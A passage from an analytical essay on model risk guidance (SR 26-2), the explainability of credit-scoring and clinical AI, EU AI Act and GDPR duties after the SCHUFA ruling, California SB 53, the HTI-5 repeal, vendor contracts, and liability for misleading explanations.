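| Sensitivity analysis (changing inputs to see how the output moves) | Recommended where appropriate | Not mentioned |
| Model with very severe flaws | The bank should reject it | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment may be warranted |
| Accountability | A model owner, with ultimate accountability | Clear roles, with individuals identified for key activities |
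| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

SR 26-2 can also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it relies heavily on complex models. A large bank that followed SR 11-7 closely could keep its existing practices and comfortably meet the new guidance.

It is now clearer that banks face only small consequences for ignoring the guidance. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization". In a footnote, they keep their power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

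If the lender skips a validation, an examiner can't criticise it merely for departing from SR 26-2. If the lender's refusal notices are inaccurate, the examiner can act on the breach of credit law. The examiner could also argue that lending on an unchecked model is itself unsafe, but would have to show why instead of just citing the guidance. That is probably easier after a loss than before one, which is a weakness in a system meant to catch errors early.

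The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that the policies could hinder oversight of AI-related risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

The agencies also removed their most direct advice on explanation, and SR 26-2 has nothing as specific. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, rescinded a handbook for examiners that the OCC had updated in 2021 to cover AI. According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), when a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the handbook called for a decision on whether the model was explainable enough for its particular use.

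### Interpretability measures or benchmarking

In SR 26-2, the agencies accept that for some models it may be more practical to assess conceptual soundness with interpretability measures or benchmarking (comparing the model with other models) than with theory. A bank can therefore validate a neural network without a theory of why each connection has its weight.

This is a reasonable concession, but the choice of method matters a lot. In the two-feature example, SHAP values can't distinguish Model A from Model B for applicants with both problems. Benchmarking would reveal Model B's flaw at once, because Model B refuses applicants with neither problem and any ordinary scorecard approves them.

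Benchmarking on past applications can't distinguish Models C and D, because they agree on every record the lender has. To tell them apart, the validator has to invent an applicant with high debt and a long history and run that case through both.

The 2011 guidance recommended sensitivity analysis that varies several inputs at the same time to find unexpected interactions, which SHAP averages away. SR 26-2 doesn't prevent a bank from doing this, and a bank that can't explain its model has more reason to do it than most banks.

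A benchmark also helps staff find cases worth reading. Suppose the lender runs 10,000 old applications through its neural network and its previous scorecard, and the results differ on 400. Neither result is necessarily wrong, but 400 files are few enough for staff to read, and they may notice that half involve people who recently moved house. In 2011 the agencies warned against being too reassured by a close match, since two models can make the same mistake.

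SR 26-2 also acknowledges that material model risk can remain even after sound modelling and rigorous validation. Users should therefore understand and communicate a model's limits, monitor its performance and draw on other information. SR 11-7 listed more tools, including limits on a model's use and holding extra capital.

### Is an explanation program itself a model?

If a bank relies on SHAP to validate its credit model or to write refusal notices, someone should arguably validate SHAP too. Whether the guidance calls for this depends on whether SHAP fits its definition of a model.

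SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, as well as deterministic rule-based processes that apply no such theories.

SHAP appears to fit. It outputs a number for each feature, and those numbers are statistical estimates when the program samples combinations of features. Averaging over background data is a statistical technique, and SHAP's formula comes from game theory, which economists have long treated as part of their subject. The calculation is also far too large to count as simple arithmetic. LIME is an even clearer case because it fits a small regression model for every applicant.

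The definition requires quantitative estimates, not forecasts, so it does not exclude SHAP for making no predictions that a bank could check against outcomes.

It could also argue that an exact SHAP calculation for a tree-based model is deterministic, since it gives the same answer every time. But being deterministic isn't enough to qualify for the exclusion, which only covers processes without an underlying theory.

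A better objection is that SHAP is just part of the credit model. Under SR 11-7, the bank would still have had to validate it, because the guidance defined every model as having a "reporting component" that turned estimates into useful business information, and required banks to validate this component along with the rest. SR 26-2 no longer mentions it, so a bank has more room to argue that its explanations need no validation of their own.

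On balance, the wording of SR 26-2 supports treating SHAP and LIME as models when a bank uses them for something important. But the agencies don't discuss explanation programs in it, and a bank that disagreed would not face criticism for that alone. The stronger reason to validate these programs is that a US lender must give accurate reasons in its adverse action notices.

The same definition also excludes several other parts of the process. A rule that refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy is a deterministic process, and so is the 25% approval limit in the German example by itself. A program that subtracts an applicant's scorecard points from an average is simple arithmetic. The drop-down menu at the student lender Earnest was not a model under any interpretation. A bank can therefore validate everything that meets SR 26-2's definition of a model without checking the deployed model as a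 whole.

If the bank does validate its explanation program, the usual steps carry over well. For conceptual soundness, the validator would ask whether the background data are the right comparison group and whether the program fills in absent features sensibly. For outcomes analysis, the validator checks the explanations against the deployed model instead of real events, by changing a factor named in a notice and seeing whether the score moves as claimed. For monitoring, the bank can rerun the explanations for a sample of refusals and count how many notices would have changed. Hwang and colleagues found that the top three reasons changed 49% of the time on one credit dataset. A validator who found that rate should not approve the program.

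### Models from a vendor

Many banks buy their models from vendors, which may refuse to share their code, data or method. SR 26-2 acknowledges this but applies the same principles to these models. The bank should still develop an understanding of the model's design, development data and performance, monitor its results, and document any changes made to suit the bank.

SR 26-2 leaves out SR 11-7's details on what a bank should get from a vendor, which were arguably the most useful part for a bank negotiating a contract. Under SR 11-7, the bank was to require evidence of how the vendor developed the product, and to expect test results and a clear statement of where it might not work. If the bank couldn't see the code, it could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. It also needed a plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the model.

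Supervisors elsewhere disagree about how well a bank must understand a vendor's model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Japan's Financial Services Agency, in principles from November 2021, accepts that validation of such a model may have to rest on the best information available. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, in standards from November 2022, forbids a bank to consider a third-party model fit for purpose if the bank doesn't fully understand it.

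The UAE rule is attractive because it gives a bank a reason to reject a vendor that won't answer questions. But a strict reading would rule out much of the AI that financial firms already use. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, about half of the firms reported only a partial understanding of their AI technologies because third parties had supplied the models. The Japanese approach is more workable, as long as a vendor's marketing material doesn't count as "best available".

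### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, such as language models, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks through a series of actions. The agencies excluded these systems as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank should instead use its existing risk management and governance practices to determine the right controls for them.

A bank that scores applications with a tree-based model therefore has federal guidance on validating it, while a bank that has a language model read the same applications does not, even though the language model is much harder to explain. The exclusion can also apply to only part of a system. If the bank trains a probe to warn when the language model is using an applicant's sex, SR 26-2 probably covers the probe, because it is an ordinary statistical classifier, but not the language model. Similarly, SR 26-2 would probably cover a SHAP list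 but not the language model that turns it into a refusal letter.

In the April bulletin, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". It would cover model risk management and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no sign that they have issued it.

By June 2026, bank examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. The framework mainly concerns the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, and it lists credit decisions among the uses.

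The OCC's framework ranks systems by the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach suits models that nobody can explain, because a bank can usually work out what a wrong refusal or payment would cost without knowing how the model works.

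However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. The law firm's summary lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when it classifies a use, and adds that some model risk principles "may be instructive". Existing law still applies in full, so a lender that uses a language model to refuse Alice credit must give her accurate reasons, just as it would if it used a scorecard.

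State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, have acted separately from the federal agencies. In September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). This may matter most for smaller banks, which SR 26-2 largely leaves to their own internal practices. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a week later a group of attorneys general pressed Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

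### The UK, Canada and Singapore

Other countries have mostly kept AI within their general rules for models, or have written separate guidance for it.

| Supervisor | Document | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) | Supervisory Statement SS1/23, May 2023 | In effect since May 2024 |
| Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) | Guideline E-23, draft in November 2023, final version in September 2025 | Due to take effect on 1 May 2027 |
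| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in AI, 2018 | Voluntary; MAS consulted on broader AI risk guidelines from November 2025 to January 2026 |

The PRA treats a lack of explainability as one factor in a model's complexity. Greater complexity raises the model's risk rating, which leads to more frequent and more intensive checks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this somewhat ironic, since it makes explanation matter most for the models that lack it. Still, it seems right for a supervisor to require more testing when a bank can't explain its model.

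The PRA's definition of a model is also broader than the American one because it allows qualitative output. A program that writes reasons in words could therefore count as a model in the UK even though it would not in the US.

In its draft of E-23, OSFI expected validators to make sure relevant stakeholders could understand a model. That goes further than SR 26-2, which only suggests interpretability measures as one option. In joint work, OSFI and the Global Risk Institute said that how much explanation a model needs depends on what needs explaining, who the audience is, how important the use is and how complex the model is.

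Singapore's principles are the most useful of the three for a refused applicant because they call for channels through which customers can ask about an AI-driven decision, appeal it and request a review. MAS has also acknowledged limits on what it can currently expect of banks, observing in 2024 that there were no established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI.

### Trading explanation for performance

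Pérez-Cruz and colleagues published their paper in September 2025, before SR 26-2, for the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors around the world. The paper addresses more directly than SR 26-2 does what a supervisor should do about a model that performs well but can't be explained.

They list five limitations of explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME:

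- An explanation may not match how the model reached its decision.
- A small change in the input can produce a very different explanation.
- An explanation that holds for some cases may not hold for a wider population.
- Nobody has a universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

Their first proposal is that banks should use inherently explainable models for critical decisions, or at least apply informative explanation techniques to models that are not inherently explainable. One technique may not be enough for a complex model, so a supervisor might require several. Experiments by Krishna and colleagues suggest some caution here, because data scientists who got conflicting explanations often just picked a favourite method.

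They also want developers to justify complexity. A bank would have to show how much better its complex model performs than simpler challengers in a range of scenarios with substantially different inputs. This is a good test because it may show that the bank doesn't need the complex model. OSFI and the Global Risk Institute have pointed out that a complex model doesn't always predict better than one people can understand.

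Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would sometimes let a bank use a complex model that falls short of the explanation standard, but only if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models and the shortfall is limited. They argue that a ban would stop banks and insurers from managing risk better and serving customers better.

In return, the bank would have to add safeguards, including frequent tests of whether the model gives stable results (some by outside parties), continuous monitoring, better control of data and human oversight. An automatic "circuit breaker" would halt the model in extreme situations, and for the most consequential uses the bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly. If a bank uses a complex model to calculate its required capital, the supervisor could restrict the model to certain types of loan or set a stricter minimum for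 the result.

Trading explainability for accuracy is easiest to justify when the bank bears the cost of a mistake. If an unexplained fraud model misses fewer frauds than a simple one, the bank can measure the gain in money. In lending, the benefits and harms fall on different people. Better predictions help the bank and probably some applicants whom the old model would have refused, but they don't help applicants who are wrongly refused and can't find out why.

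The proposal also has a measurement problem. A supervisor would have to decide whether a model's explanation gap is small, but the paper lists the lack of an accepted measure of an explanation's correctness as a limitation. It also gives no figure for how much better the complex model has to be. Without agreed numbers, a bank could describe almost any gap as limited and almost any improvement as significant.

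The safeguards would catch some errors much better than others. A circuit breaker might stop the model if refusals jumped from 30% to 60% of applications overnight, but not if the model had wrongly refused the same small group of people every day since launch, because nothing would change. Stability tests have a similar weakness, since Model B gives perfectly stable results.

### Protecting the bank or the customer

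Model risk management has two advantages over a right to reasons in dealing with what an explanation leaves out. Validators have to consider how much error remains after they have done their best, whereas a lender can write a refusal notice without considering this. Under SR 11-7, a named owner inside the bank was also accountable for the model's performance, so a validator who found a problem knew whom to contact. SR 26-2 keeps the principle of clearly assigned responsibility but is vaguer about who has final authority.

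But this system protects the bank, not applicants like Alice. SR 26-2 defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and refusing one creditworthy applicant costs a bank very little. The remedies can even hurt applicants. SR 11-7 let banks account for uncertainty by making a model's output more severe, which in a credit model means higher risk estimates and more refusals.

The people best placed to notice a problem with a model may have little reason to raise it. In 2011 the agencies warned that a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. For example, a manager whose loans are performing well will not usually look for applicants the bank should have approved but rejected.

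Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also found that duties to the customers affected by a model were the only aspect that none of the model risk guidelines they reviewed explicitly covered. They recommend adding simple explanations and channels for complaints and redress. They reason that neglecting customers could seriously damage a firm's reputation, which is again a risk to the bank.

Neither US document gives Alice a right to see the validation report on the model used to refuse her application, and the report might not help her if she saw it. A bank can show that the model predicts defaults accurately, runs on secure code and has an accountable owner, and still send her three reasons that would change if it ran SHAP again. SR 26-2 includes no step for checking the reasons in a notice against the model, unless the bank decides that the program producing those reasons is also a model.

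## How is responsibility divided between a model's maker and the organisation that uses it?

A bank that buys its credit model from a vendor may be unable to check the reasons in its own refusal notices. The vendor could check them but never deals with the applicant. The Court of Justice of the European Union faced this problem in a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

### The SCHUFA ruling

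A bank refused a loan to a woman, whom the courts call OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which elements it counted or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

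Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. SCHUFA calculated scores automatically, but a bank employee made the final decision on whether to grant a loan. According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, companies had generally understood that a human at the last step kept them outside Article 22.

On that understanding, OQ could not make anyone explain her score. The German court hearing her case pointed out that SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic because it made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't have the information. The Court of Justice closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that too low a score almost always led to a refusal.

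The ruling affects whether scoring is lawful, as well as how it must be explained. Article 22 prohibits automated decisions of this kind unless they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. Germany had a law on scoring, but the German court read it as covering only the operator's use of a score, not the maker's creation of it. The Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether the law was an adequate basis for SCHUFA's work.

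The lender still has to answer for its own part in the decision. It chooses the approval limit, adds its own information about the applicant and decides how far to trust the score. OQ might therefore need explanations from both SCHUFA and the bank to understand a single refusal. The bank could tell her its limit, which SCHUFA probably couldn't, but she would need SCHUFA to explain why her score was low.

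The ruling also makes the scoring company's duties depend on how lenders use its scores. Suppose one lender automatically refuses everybody below a fixed score, while another buys the same score but considers it alongside other information and often departs from it. The score is an automated decision in the first case and probably not in the second. The Court gave no percentage for "strongly". The scoring company also may not know how closely each lender follows its scores unless the contract requires lenders to report it.

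### The maker's documents and the operator's duties

SCHUFA calculated OQ's score itself, so it handled her personal data. Many vendors instead sell software that lenders run on their own computers, and the ruling doesn't cover those vendors. The EU AI Act does, because it places duties on anyone who supplies or uses a high-risk system, such as a credit-scoring model.

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the maker to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The documentation covers the system's general logic, main design choices, training data, test results and foreseeable unintended outcomes. This is the fullest account of a model that the Act requires, but the maker writes it for regulators, and a lender has no general right to see it.

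The lender gets the instructions for use, which under Article 13 must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. They must also help the operator interpret the output.

It is hard to write instructions that are both concise and complete for a neural network with hundreds of inputs. If a maker knew that its model refused people with little debt and a long credit history, as Model B does, it would clearly have to warn its customers. But if it had never tested the model on such applicants, its instructions could contain no false statement and still leave the lender unprepared for those refusals. A regulator would then have to show that the maker should have run those tests.

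Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the organisation using the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If the organisation controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. If it has reason to think that the system endangers people's safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the maker and the regulator and stop using the system. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following existing EU rules on banks' internal governance.

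This arrangement works best for problems the maker already knows about. The lender follows the instructions when monitoring the system, so it is unlikely to monitor for anything they leave out.

### Penalties and start dates

Under the AI Act, a company that gives a regulator or certification body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This provision does not cover misleading a customer or a refused applicant.

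A maker whose instructions mislead its customers would instead be in breach of Article 13, and the maximum for that is €15 million or 3% of turnover. The same maximum applies to an operator that breaches Article 26, so a lender that ignores good instructions risks as large a fine as a maker that writes bad ones. (Smaller companies face lower limits.)

Regulators can't yet enforce these duties for high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for both makers and operators of credit-scoring systems. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commission had proposed to start the duties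 only when technical standards were ready, but the legislators preferred fixed dates.

The Omnibus clarified a grace period for systems already on the market when the duties begin, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes. The Act's high-risk rules apply to these systems only once their design changes significantly. A private lender that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for years without having any duties under Article 26.

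Makers and operators already share a modest duty to take measures to help their staff understand AI, as Data Protection Report confirms. A loan officer who treats a SHAP list as advice on how to get approved would benefit from such training.

### When an operator becomes the maker

A lender that uses a model can take on all of the maker's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen: the operator rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A lender that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants becomes the maker of a high-risk system, even if it never changes the underlying model.

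The lender would then have to write the technical documentation for a model it did not build. Blue Note Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* explains that Article 25 requires the original maker to cooperate closely and supply the necessary information. But that obligation does not apply if the maker clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A single line in the chatbot's terms of use could therefore leave the lender answerable for a system without any right to the maker's documents about it.

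The alternative would make a chatbot company document its product for every use a customer might think of, including uses it had forbidden. The arrangement seems harsh, but the lender can avoid the problem by choosing a product whose maker accepts the use.

### Documentation for general-purpose models

Makers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have had separate documentation duties under Article 53 since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information about the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build it into their own AI systems. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from both unless the model poses a systemic risk. A lender that buys a finished loan assistant therefore depends on the company that built it to pass on the relevant information.

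The rules are less strict for a lender that fine-tunes a general-purpose model (trains it further on its own data). According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the lender becomes the maker of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses the numerical threshold for this in the Commission's guidelines, which is one third of the computing used to train the original model.

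Very few lenders would come near the threshold. For a model of a given size, training computation is roughly proportional to the amount of text processed. If the original maker trained on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), the lender would have to fine-tune on about 3.3 trillion to reach it. Fifty thousand loan applications of 1,000 tokens each come to 50 million tokens, less than 1/60,000 of that amount.

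Fine-tuning on so little text can still change which applicants the model recommends. The original maker remains responsible for the general-purpose model's documentation, which would not describe the lender's version. If the lender uses its version to score applicants, the lender would probably count as the maker of a high-risk system under Article 25, so it would have to document that version itself from December 2027. Orrick finds the division of responsibility unclear, so it suggests ways for the two companies to address it in their contract.

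### California's rule on false statements

The US has no law as comprehensive, and its disclosure rules cover particular industries or risks. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most advanced models. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety law. The law requires these developers to publish transparency reports, and the largest must also publish their safety frameworks.

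Developers can use a system card or model card as the transparency report that California's SB 53 requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives these cards a legal weight in California that they lack elsewhere in the US. The law firm ZwillGen notes that, for large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks.

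The legislature softened the ban before passing it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it added an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The exception protects a developer only if it believed its statement and that belief was reasonable. Suppose a system card states that a probe catches nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. If the developer tested the probe carefully and saw no sign of trouble, the exception would probably apply even if the probe later turned out to miss long requests. If its own staff had already reported that problem, the people who wrote the card might still have believed the claim, but their belief would be hard to call reasonable. Article 13 of the AI Act has no such exception, although regulators must consider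 whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set the fine.

One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban on false statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. This is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts. It applies less to the required reports, where silence could itself be a violation, though a developer could still keep those reports vague.

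SB 53 does not help Alice or OQ. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could make a false statement about how its model treats loan applicants without breaching the law's ban on false statements, though consumer protection laws might apply.

### The repeal of the health-IT disclosure rule

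American hospitals have a rule much closer to Article 13, but most of it is about to disappear. Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, such as a score that warns of sepsis. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some, including who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known limits, how the maker validated it, and how well it works. Makers have also had to manage each tool's risks.

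The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised the repeal on 26 October 2026 in a rule called HTI-5. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so makers must still meet the requirement until then. HTI-5 also ends the duty to keep the source attributes and risk practices up to date, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

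ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to a comment letter from the California Attorney General (2026). The final rule removes only 14, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). ONC still kept the repeal of the AI requirements, although a large majority of the public comments on the repeal opposed it.

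Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the repeal. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of the final rule, ONC found that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients. ONC also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

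The first reason is probably true but doesn't justify the repeal. A nurse on a night shift has no time to read about training data, but some comments pointed out that the real readers are the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor these tools. The third reason is weak for tools outside the FDA's review, which according to Nonalgorithmic include many built into health records.

The rule did not apply to hospitals that build tools for their own use, according to DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023). Certification is also voluntary, though hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

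A model card would also have missed some of the most useful information, which comes from observing a tool in use. Medicare is testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states, and Nonalgorithmic describes records of the pilot that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. So the clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). This isn't an error rate, since an AI that passes doubtful cases to a clinician may be working as intended. But Medicare could calculate it only by recording both the AI's decisions and the clinicians' decisions.

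### What a contract can and can't move

After 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

Four kinds of contract clause matter most. A disclaimer limits what the maker promises, for example by supplying the model "as is" or stating that the operator is responsible for every decision. A warranty commits the maker to a specific promise. An audit right lets the operator inspect the maker's records or test the model. An indemnity requires one party to cover the other's losses from certain claims.

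Vendors commonly warrant that their software will perform substantially as its documentation describes. If the documentation is a model card that reports one accuracy figure, the vendor has promised only that figure. A vendor that describes its model in more detail takes on more liability, which gives vendors a reason to keep their cards short. A lender buying a model can counter this by listing in the contract the tests and groups of applicants that the card must cover.

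An indemnity may also be worth less than it appears. Suppose a lender pays £200,000 a year for a scoring model, and the contract caps the vendor's total liability at one year's fees. If the vendor's mistake costs the lender £2 million in refunds and legal fees, the vendor pays £200,000 and the lender bears the other £1.8 million.

For explanations, the audit right is probably the most valuable of the four, particularly if it lets the lender rerun old applications on the version of the model that decided them. A rerun could show that the reasons in a notice were false before anyone relies on them, while an indemnity only pays the lender after something has gone wrong. Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often operators get such terms.

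A contract generally binds only the companies that sign it. A vendor can agree to reimburse a lender for an inaccurate refusal notice, but the lender still owes the applicant an accurate one. The AI Act, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, makes a limited exception when an operator puts its own name on a high-risk system, by letting the companies agree to allocate the maker's obligations differently. The clause on substantial modifications has no such exception, so a lender that rebuilds a model can't use its contract to leave the maker's duties with the vendor.

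### An accurate card and two later changes

Suppose a vendor sells a credit model with an accurate model card. In the card, the vendor says the model is intended for people with at least three years of credit history and recommends refusing anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%. At that limit, the model refuses 8% of applicants who would have repaid.

The lender, which runs the model on its own computers, then lowers the limit to 20%. This raises wrongful refusals among the same kind of applicant to 13%. A few months later it starts offering loans to recent immigrants, many of whom have short credit histories, and the model wrongly refuses 30% of those who would have repaid. If the new group makes up 40% of all creditworthy applicants, the overall rate is

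0.6 × 13% + 0.4 × 30% = 19.8%

The rate is now about two and a half times the figure on the card, although the card is still correct about what the vendor tested. The vendor could easily have prevented part of the misunderstanding by reporting results for several limits, but it couldn't have covered the new customers without data on them. The lender may not notice the change, because refused applicants leave no repayment record.

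| Rules | What the vendor answers for | What the lender answers for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Nothing to the applicant, unless it calculates the scores itself as SCHUFA did | Explaining the procedure it actually applied, including the 20% limit |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Whether its original instructions were correct and complete | Using the model outside the instructions, and possibly all of the maker's duties |
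| US Regulation B | Nothing directly | Giving accurate principal reasons for each refusal |
| SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing |
| A typical warranty | Performance as the card describes | Losses from use that the card doesn't cover |

The AI Act is the hardest to apply. Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the maker didn't plan for it when assessing the system and the modification either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose. If the instructions let customers choose any limit between 10% and 30%, the vendor planned for the lower limit, and the lender remains an operator. If the vendor assessed the model only at 25%, a regulator could reasonably argue that the lender has modified it.

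It is also unclear whether lending to the new customers, who have short histories, counts as a substantial modification. The Act defines a system's intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use in the maker's instructions, so lending to these customers arguably changes the purpose. But a substantial modification requires a change to the system, and the lender has only used it on different people's applications. According to CERRE, guidelines on this question were still in preparation in June 2026.

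If the lender is still an operator, it has broken its duty under Article 26 to follow the instructions. If it has become the maker, it must test and document the model for the new population itself, and the vendor must help by supplying information. The second outcome would help the immigrants more, because somebody would finally have to measure how the model treats them. A refused applicant could also ask the lender for an explanation under Article 86.

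The vendor may share the blame. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and to keep collecting information about how their systems perform after sale. A vendor that publishes results only for a limit of 25% would find it hard to argue that its instructions are complete if most of its customers lower that limit within a year.

The position is simpler in the United States. The lender must give a refused immigrant the true principal reasons for the refusal, such as a short credit history, no matter who built the model. If the lender is a bank, supervisors would also expect it to have validated the vendor's model for the new use. If the lender asks the vendor for compensation, the vendor can point to the three-year requirement on its model card.

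Suppose a hospital bought a sepsis tool validated on adults, lowered the alert threshold and began using it on a children's ward. Until 28 December 2026, the maker of the certified software has to disclose which patients the tool is for and how it was validated, so the hospital could at least discover the mismatch by reading those attributes. After that date, the hospital can count on having this information only if its contract requires it.

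## Who pays when a wrong explanation leads to harm?

Who pays depends mainly on the kind of loss. A patient injured because of a faulty AI tool can usually sue the hospital, the tool's maker or both. A loan applicant who loses money by acting on a misleading refusal letter has a much weaker claim, and often nobody pays. Both claimants have to decide whether the harm came from the model or from relying on its explanation, because each requires different evidence.

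### Harm from the model or from the explanation

Suppose a hospital's sepsis tool gives a very sick patient a low risk score, the doctor sends the patient home, and the patient dies. The family would argue that the model was wrong, so its documented explanation would hardly matter to their case. They would need the score, the medical notes, and an expert who can tell the court whether a competent doctor would have sent the patient home without the score.

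Suppose the tool correctly gives a high score but lists recent surgery as the main reason, when the model was responding to falling blood pressure. The doctor attributes the alert to the surgery and waits six hours to act. Evidence about the model's accuracy won't help the patient's family, because the model was right. They need to know what the screen showed, what an accurate explanation would have listed, and whether the doctor would have acted sooner after seeing it. The hospital may have stored the score but not the explanation, and a new SHAP run could produce a different list from the one the doctor read.

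The claim about the explanation also has an extra step to prove. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients treated late die, compared with 15 of every 100 treated promptly. Prompt treatment would have saved 25 of those 40, so the chance that the delay caused this death is 62.5%. If there is a 70% chance that an accurate explanation would have changed the doctor's mind, the chance that the explanation caused the death is

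0.7 × 0.625 = 44%

Common-law courts usually ask whether each step is more likely than not, taken separately. Both steps pass, so the family could still win. But the doctor's evidence about the 70% needs some caution, because the family might also sue the doctor, who has an obvious reason to blame the screen.

The same distinction applies to Alice, the refused loan applicant. If she argues that the model was wrong about her, she has to show that she would have repaid, which is hard because she never received the loan. If she argues that the letter misled her, she needs the letter, the lender's actual reasons, and proof of what she did in response. Suppose she spent £400 disputing late payments when the real problem was a mistaken credit-use figure. Her receipts prove the £400. To claim for the lost loan as well, she would have to show that she would have corrected the credit-use figure if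 the letter had identified it, and that the lender would then have approved her. The best evidence that the lender would have approved her would be a run of the old model on the corrected application, if the lender still has the model.

### Negligence

In common-law countries, a negligence claimant generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and was careless, and that the carelessness caused a kind of loss the law compensates. A hospital clearly owes its patients a duty, so the dispute would mostly be about whether a reasonable hospital would have tested the tool instead of trusting its explanations.

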